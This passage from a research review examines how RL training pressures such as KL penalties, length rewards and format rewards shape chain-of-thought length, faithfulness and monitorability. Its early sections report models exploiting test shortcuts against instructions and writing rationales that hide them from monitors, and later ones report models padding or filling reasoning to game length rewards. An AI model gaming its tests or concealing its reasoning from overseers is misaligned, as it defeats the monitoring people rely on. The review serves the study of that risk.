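Kwiatkowski and colleagues preserved the rationales in their runs with KL anchoring, but did not measure whether a monitor could learn anything from them. *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AISI, 2026) found that an anchor can make rationales less faithful.

The team trained models on programming problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. Flaws in the training environment allowed a model to pass the tests without solving the problem. The prompt described these shortcuts and told the model not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests, so the models learned to use them anyway. The team counted a rationale as unfaithful if it did not match the output, for example if it described an honest attempt but the submitted code used a shortcut.

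Across three random seeds, Olmo-3-32B's rationales were consistently less faithful with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) than without one. In a single comparison using Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of rationales were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The high rate without the penalty shows that the penalty is not the only cause of unfaithfulness. The team suspects that earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions had taught Qwen to describe honest work on such problems.

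When the team applied the KL penalty only to the output, the rate of unfaithful rationales roughly halved. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful rationales made nearly all rationales faithful, even with the KL penalty in place. But the same kind of model-based judge was used both to apply the added penalty and to measure faithfulness, so the policy may have learned partly to satisfy the judge.

On separate tests, models that used the shortcuts and described them faithfully in their rationales showed misaligned behaviour about three times as often as models that left them out. Golechha and colleagues suggest that reasoning openly about the shortcuts may cause a model to absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. If so, a model whose reasoning is more readable may also behave worse.

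### KL as a hidden reward on the rationale

The reward in these experiments did not depend on what the rationale said, as long as it had the right format. The KL penalty did. For a fixed policy, the standard penalty is equivalent to giving each rationale token $z_t$ an extra reward of

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(z_t \mid p, z_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z_t \mid p, z_{<t})}$$

This is negative when training has made a token more likely than under the base policy. The penalty therefore rewards text that resembles the base policy's, and if the base policy seldom uses the shortcuts, it will rarely write about them.

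Suppose the base policy would write a sentence about using a shortcut once in 10,000 responses, and the trained policy writes it half the time. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty for the sentence is $0.02 \times \ln 5000 \approx 0.17$ units of reward, while the reward for a successful shortcut was 4. If the model has to work out the shortcut in its rationale, dropping that text could lose the 4 points, so the penalty has little influence. But if it can use the shortcut without writing about it, the reward is 4 either way and the penalty favours leaving the sentence out. When every response in a group succeeds, the reward gives no training signal, so only the penalty affects the update.

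Golechha and colleagues apply a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues that separates rewards for the output from rewards for the rationale. The two conflict when text that scores well as a rationale cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. Golechha and colleagues currently hypothesize that the KL penalty acts as an unstated reward for the rationale and suppresses mentions of the shortcut. The divergence on rationale tokens was much lower when rationales were unfaithful, which is consistent with this hypothesis, though the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss.

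The exact optimum derived earlier suggests that the form of the penalty may matter. Suppose the base policy mentions using a shortcut in one rationale in 1,000 and then uses it half the time, but uses it in only one in 100,000 of the responses that don't mention it. Mentioned use is then about 50 times as common as unmentioned use. Both earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps that ratio, and about 98% of the responses that use a shortcut would mention it. A penalty on the whole response would therefore favour faithful rationales, because unmentioned use is much less likely under the base policy.

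Golechha and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, so each token's penalty affects only that token's probability. An unexpected shortcut in the output is penalized there, but the KL gradient does not also penalize the rationale for omitting it. The rationale can therefore stop matching the output. This might also help explain why limiting the penalty to the output worked better, since the policy could then mention the shortcut in the rationale without a penalty, while using it unannounced still incurred a larger penalty in the output. The team did not compare a penalty in the loss with one in the reward, so this is a conjecture. It also depends on the base policy. If the base policy often uses shortcuts without mentioning them, either form would preserve that habit.

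### Would this happen in production training?

Golechha and colleagues are unsure how likely the effect is. It requires a flaw in the training environment and a model that can exploit the flaw without reasoning in text, and it is more likely if something rewards rationales that omit the flaw. The first two conditions are plausible. The team notes that some of Anthropic's real training environments contained the same flaws, and in its own tests, three commercial models could almost always identify known flaws without writing a rationale.

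But the experiments used the same three easy shortcuts on every problem, which may have made them unusually easy to learn without reasoning. Developers may also filter out such shortcuts, and their models' reasoning may be more faithful to begin with. The team also doesn't know whether leading developers use a KL penalty. It lists DeepSeek and Kimi among the open models trained with a KL penalty or something similar, but Lambert reports that recent Kimi recipes have none.

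*Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* reviews how developers train open models and reports that many do not state what pressure they put on rationales. Where they do, the pressure can be strong. MiniMax-M1's developers trained its rationales against a reward model, and a harsh length penalty left Kimi K2 with at most a paragraph of reasoning. Golechha and colleagues argue that developers who say they do not optimise the rationale should also disclose indirect pressures such as KL penalties.

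### Full-length rationales with nothing to find

A model can become harder to monitor even if its rationales stay the same length. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a test that deliberately rewarded a model for rationales that made its later actions hard to predict. At first, monitorability fell mainly because the rationales became much shorter. Their length then stabilised, but monitorability kept falling as the model filled them with repetitions of a single word, such as "Weasel".

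That kind of failure is easy to spot by reading a few samples. An anchored rationale that describes an honest attempt is harder to catch, because it is fluent and looks like the base policy's normal work. It would pass both a token-count check and Twist and colleagues' test for valid rationales, which ignores their content. If a monitor can find no sign of the cue or shortcut that determined the output, a 400-token rationale scores zero on g-mean², the same as an empty one, though the empty one at least makes it obvious that the reasoning is missing.

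## What other remedies exist, and do they cost less?

Developers can reward reasoning directly instead of holding the model near the base policy. Several rewards of this kind have kept rationales long, and some have also raised accuracy. But rewarding length alone produced nonsense or filler.

### Three length rewards at Netflix

Dong and colleagues tested three length rewards on yes-or-no questions that human annotators had answered using Netflix's guidelines. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps, sampling eight responses per prompt. A response earned 1 if it matched the annotators' answer and 0 otherwise.

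Plain GRPO shortened completions on sensitive queries by about 130 tokens and lowered macro-F1 to 0.749. The untrained model scored 0.748 without reasoning, so the remaining text was evidently of little use.

The rationales shortened even though training included a KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.04, 40 times the value in the audio run where reasoning nearly vanished, and a coefficient of 0.01 gave consistent results. By the earlier bell-curve formula, if lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a drop of 130 tokens at β = 0.04 requires the reward to rise by about 0.05 for every 100 tokens removed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can triple the reward's weight, so an accuracy gain of less than two percentage points per 100 tokens removed could produce that drop.

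The team then added a length term to the reward in three ways. Let $L$ be the length of the response and $r$ the reward for the answer:

- The uncapped reward rises with length without limit.
- The target reward is $r + \lambda\min(0,\, L - 1000)$, which penalises every token short of 1,000. It has the same form as the length penalty that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used.
- The conditional reward is $r + \lambda L$ for a correct response shorter than 1,000 tokens, and $r$ for any other response.

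The paper gives λ as 0.0002. If that value applies to all three, and the uncapped reward is $r + \lambda L$, five possible responses would earn the following:

| Response | Uncapped | Target | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 170 tokens | 1.03 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Wrong, 170 tokens | 0.03 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Wrong, 900 tokens | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8,192 tokens | 1.64 | 0 | 0 |

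Under the uncapped reward, a wrong response that fills the whole 8,192-token limit beats a correct one of ordinary length. The trained model did fill the limit, with repetitive nonsense. The results for two of the four tasks were:

| Training | Sensitive queries: macro-F1 | Tokens | Title answers the query: macro-F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| GRPO | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
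| Uncapped | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Conditional | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

Always giving the more common answer on a yes-or-no task would score at least 0.33, which is higher than the uncapped scores. Many responses probably reached the limit before giving an answer. With the target reward, the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Only the conditional reward raised the score above its starting value.

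Each score is an average over five runs that differed by less than 0.01, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. The GRPO score is puzzling, though, because the team used the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, and an early GRPO checkpoint should have scored close to the untrained model's 0.805.

A more important gap is that Dong and colleagues do not report the final score of the model trained to answer directly, though they observed that it improved faster during training. The model trained with the conditional reward outperformed a collapsed model and an untrained one, but it is unclear whether it would outperform the one trained to answer directly.

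### Paying only for correct answers

Dong and colleagues credit the gain to the condition that the answer must be correct. But this condition only weakly discourages filler, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is often right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with 170 tokens and can pad its responses to 900 tokens without changing its accuracy. Padding would raise its expected reward by 0.15 under the target reward and by 0.12 under the conditional one.

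Groups in which every answer is wrong may explain more of the difference. Under the target reward, GRPO's rescaling magnifies differences in length within such a group, as it did with penalties on long wrong answers, so the model learns to make failed reasoning longer. Under the conditional reward, every response in the group earns zero, so the group has no effect.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rewarded short responses instead of long ones. By their count, training collapsed in all eight cases where the length term varied continuously across wrong answers, but in only one of six where the term applied only to correct answers or had a simple threshold.

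A penalty can also target wrong answers that are suspiciously short. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a Qwen vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and its responses shrank as its training reward rose. They added a penalty for any wrong response shorter than the shortest correct response in its group:

$$R_i^{\text{length}} = -\min\{\max(L_{\min} - L_i,\, 0),\; P_{\max}\}$$

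Here $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct response and $P_{\max}$ is the maximum penalty. If the correct responses in a group have 120 and 300 tokens, a wrong response of 50 tokens receives a penalty, but one of 200 tokens does not.

The penalty stopped the decline in length but did not improve average performance. Across three training runs, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 44.5% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and from 67.4% to 68.0% on a similar benchmark. It lowered accuracy on the other three, including from 25.9% to 24.1% on MATH-Vision. The average over all five was 43.1% with or without the penalty.

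This remedy is also weakest where collapse is most likely, on tasks that a model can do without reasoning. In most groups on such tasks, at least one direct answer will be correct. This makes $L_{\min}$ so small that almost no wrong answer is short enough to be penalized.

### Why more length is not the aim

A reward that lengthens rationales can make them too long. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models without a KL penalty and varied the strength of several penalties on long responses. In most of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalty setting scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. The model trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

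The team drew many samples for each problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. This majority-vote accuracy kept improving with length even where the accuracy of individual samples fell. Suppose 40 of 64 samples are correct at a moderate length, but only 30 are correct at a greater length, with the other 34 scattered over many different wrong answers. The most common answer is right both times, but the chance that a single sample is right falls from 63% to 47%. Long reasoning therefore suits a developer who can take a majority vote over many samples better than one who relies on a single sample.

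The peak also depends on the model and the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics benchmark in the study, the two Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest responses tested. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger one. Because the peak varies, any fixed length target is a guess. Dong and colleagues report only one target, 1,000 tokens, and their model's responses grew almost to that length. A shorter target might have worked as well, or better.

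Longer responses can also fail for more mundane reasons. In an example from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO kept looping and never gave its final answer in the required format.

ACOER, a method from Lee and colleagues, rewards correct responses for being short and adjusts the weight of that reward during training according to accuracy. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over 100 steps. The method also measures brevity against a moving average length of recent correct responses, so that the bonus does not keep growing as responses get shorter.

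After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training, while using 62% fewer tokens. The two runs with a fixed bonus ended at 84.4% and 59.6%. Most of the remaining loss was on the hardest problems, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Unlike a KL penalty, this method does not preserve unnecessary length. However, it would not protect reasoning on a task where direct answers work during training, because accuracy would hold as the rationales shrank and the pressure to shorten them would keep rising.

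### Rewards for the presence of reasoning

A format reward can encourage reasoning without specifying its length. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, used one to train an audio model for StepFun, with PPO and no KL penalty. On audio questions, the model earned 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for including reasoning.

Without the format reward for reasoning, responses shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 over 60 iterations. With it, they stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens in the later iterations. Accuracy on the audio benchmark MMAU was 77.7% with the reward and 76.5% without it. If the team used the 1,000-question version of MMAU, the difference is 12 questions, which could be chance. The results better support the conclusion that longer rationales did no harm than that they improved accuracy.

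The reason this reward worked is unclear, because a 1,500-token rationale earns the same 0.2 as a 3,000-token one. One possible explanation is that the 1,500-token average included many responses with no rationale. The model had learned to write such responses before reinforcement learning began, because only 10% of the audio examples in its initial training had a written rationale and the rest had an empty reasoning block. A reward for the presence of reasoning would directly discourage these responses.

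Format rewards have often failed to preserve reasoning elsewhere. The reasoning of the model that compared research ideas collapsed even with a format reward, and some of the models trained on visual-spatial questions earned the reward by writing the reasoning markers with nothing between them. A useful format reward has to check that there is text between the markers, but a single sentence may still be enough to earn it.

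Loose format rules can also make responses too long. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the format reward required only markers around the reasoning, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Length rose rapidly and the reward stagnated. *Ring-Zero* fixed this by also requiring markers around the answer and an immediate stop after them.

### Changing the data or the updates

Some remedies leave the reward unchanged, such as selecting training questions by difficulty. Tian and colleagues compared training on two sets of audio questions, chosen by how often an earlier version of the model had answered them correctly in eight attempts. With questions it had answered correctly three to six times, responses stayed at 2,300 to 2,800 tokens. With questions it had failed every time, responses fell to between 1,800 and 2,000 tokens, and the reward collapsed after iteration 50.

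The team explains that some of the failed questions cannot be answered from the audio, such as which make of car an engine sound comes from. Long reasoning cannot help with those, so training has no success to reinforce. Selecting questions requires only the extra sampling needed to sort them. The team also tried training on 200,000 unsorted questions, which did no better than the small, selected set.

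Reusing old samples can also shorten reasoning. In preliminary runs, Nohara and colleagues sampled responses to 512 prompts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the later updates used responses from an outdated policy. Response length and validation scores both declined. When they sampled 64 prompts at a time and made one update from each batch, length grew and scores remained stable. With this setup, the mismatch between generation and training software that Lambert describes was also much smaller. A developer who sees rationales shrinking might check for reused samples before adding a penalty, which would only mask the problem.

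The warm start that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried belongs here too, since it changes what the model can do before reinforcement learning starts.

### The remedies compared

No published study appears to compare all these remedies on one task. Kwiatkowski and colleagues come closest. They tested KL anchoring, a length penalty and a warm start on the same proofs, and none of the three did better than supervised fine-tuning without rationales.

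Some other remedies seem to have smaller downsides than KL anchoring, but they faced easier comparisons. The best evidence that preserving reasoning can be worthwhile comes from the audio run with evolving rubrics, where the rubric-trained model beat the plain GRPO model by 2.8 to 3.6 points on three benchmarks. The plain GRPO model had almost stopped reasoning, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained to answer directly. However, the gain was expensive because it relied on a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write and apply the criteria. Gemini listened to each clip and saw the correct answer, so some of the improvement may reflect its knowledge rather than the value of longer reasoning.

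The effects in the table are relative to the same training without the remedy, unless the entry gives another comparison.

| Remedy | What it constrains | How it can fail or be gamed | Effect on length | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL anchoring, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Distance from the base policy | Familiar text that has no effect on the answer | Longer with a higher β | Reference answers less probable |
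| Penalty below a minimum length, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Length, whatever the answer | Filler | Longer with a higher threshold | Reference answers less probable |
| Target length, Dong and colleagues | Length, whatever the answer | Filler | 990 tokens, against 170 | Macro-F1 0.760, against 0.749 |
| Uncapped length reward, Dong and colleagues | Nothing beyond the token limit | Nonsense up to the limit | 8,192 tokens, against 170 | Macro-F1 0.210, against 0.749 |
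| Length bonus for correct answers, Dong and colleagues | Length of correct responses | Padding around a lucky guess | 980 tokens, against 170 | Macro-F1 0.851, against 0.749 |
| Penalty on short wrong answers, Gulhane and Indurthi | Length of wrong responses | One correct direct answer disables it | Decline stopped | Average unchanged at 43.1% |
| Adaptive brevity bonus, Lee and colleagues | Pressure to shorten | Accuracy holds while reasoning disappears | 2,134 tokens, against 5,553 before training | 88.4%, against 88.8% before training |
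| Format reward, Tian and colleagues | Presence of a rationale | A token sentence | 2,300–2,800 tokens, against under 1,500 | 77.7%, against 76.5% |
| Evolving rubrics with a mild length penalty, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* | Content of the rationale | Text written to please the judge | Stable, against nearly zero | 78.0%, against 75.2%, on one benchmark |
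| Questions of moderate difficulty, Tian and colleagues | Training data | Questions become too easy as the model improves | 2,300–2,800 tokens, against 1,800–2,000 on failed questions | Higher and steadier training reward |
| One update per batch, Nohara and colleagues | Age of the samples | Does not remove a reward for direct answers | Growth instead of decline | Stable validation scores instead of a decline |
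| Warm start, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Skill at answering after a rationale | Rationales that add nothing | 100–200 tokens, against about 5 | About equal to supervised fine-tuning |
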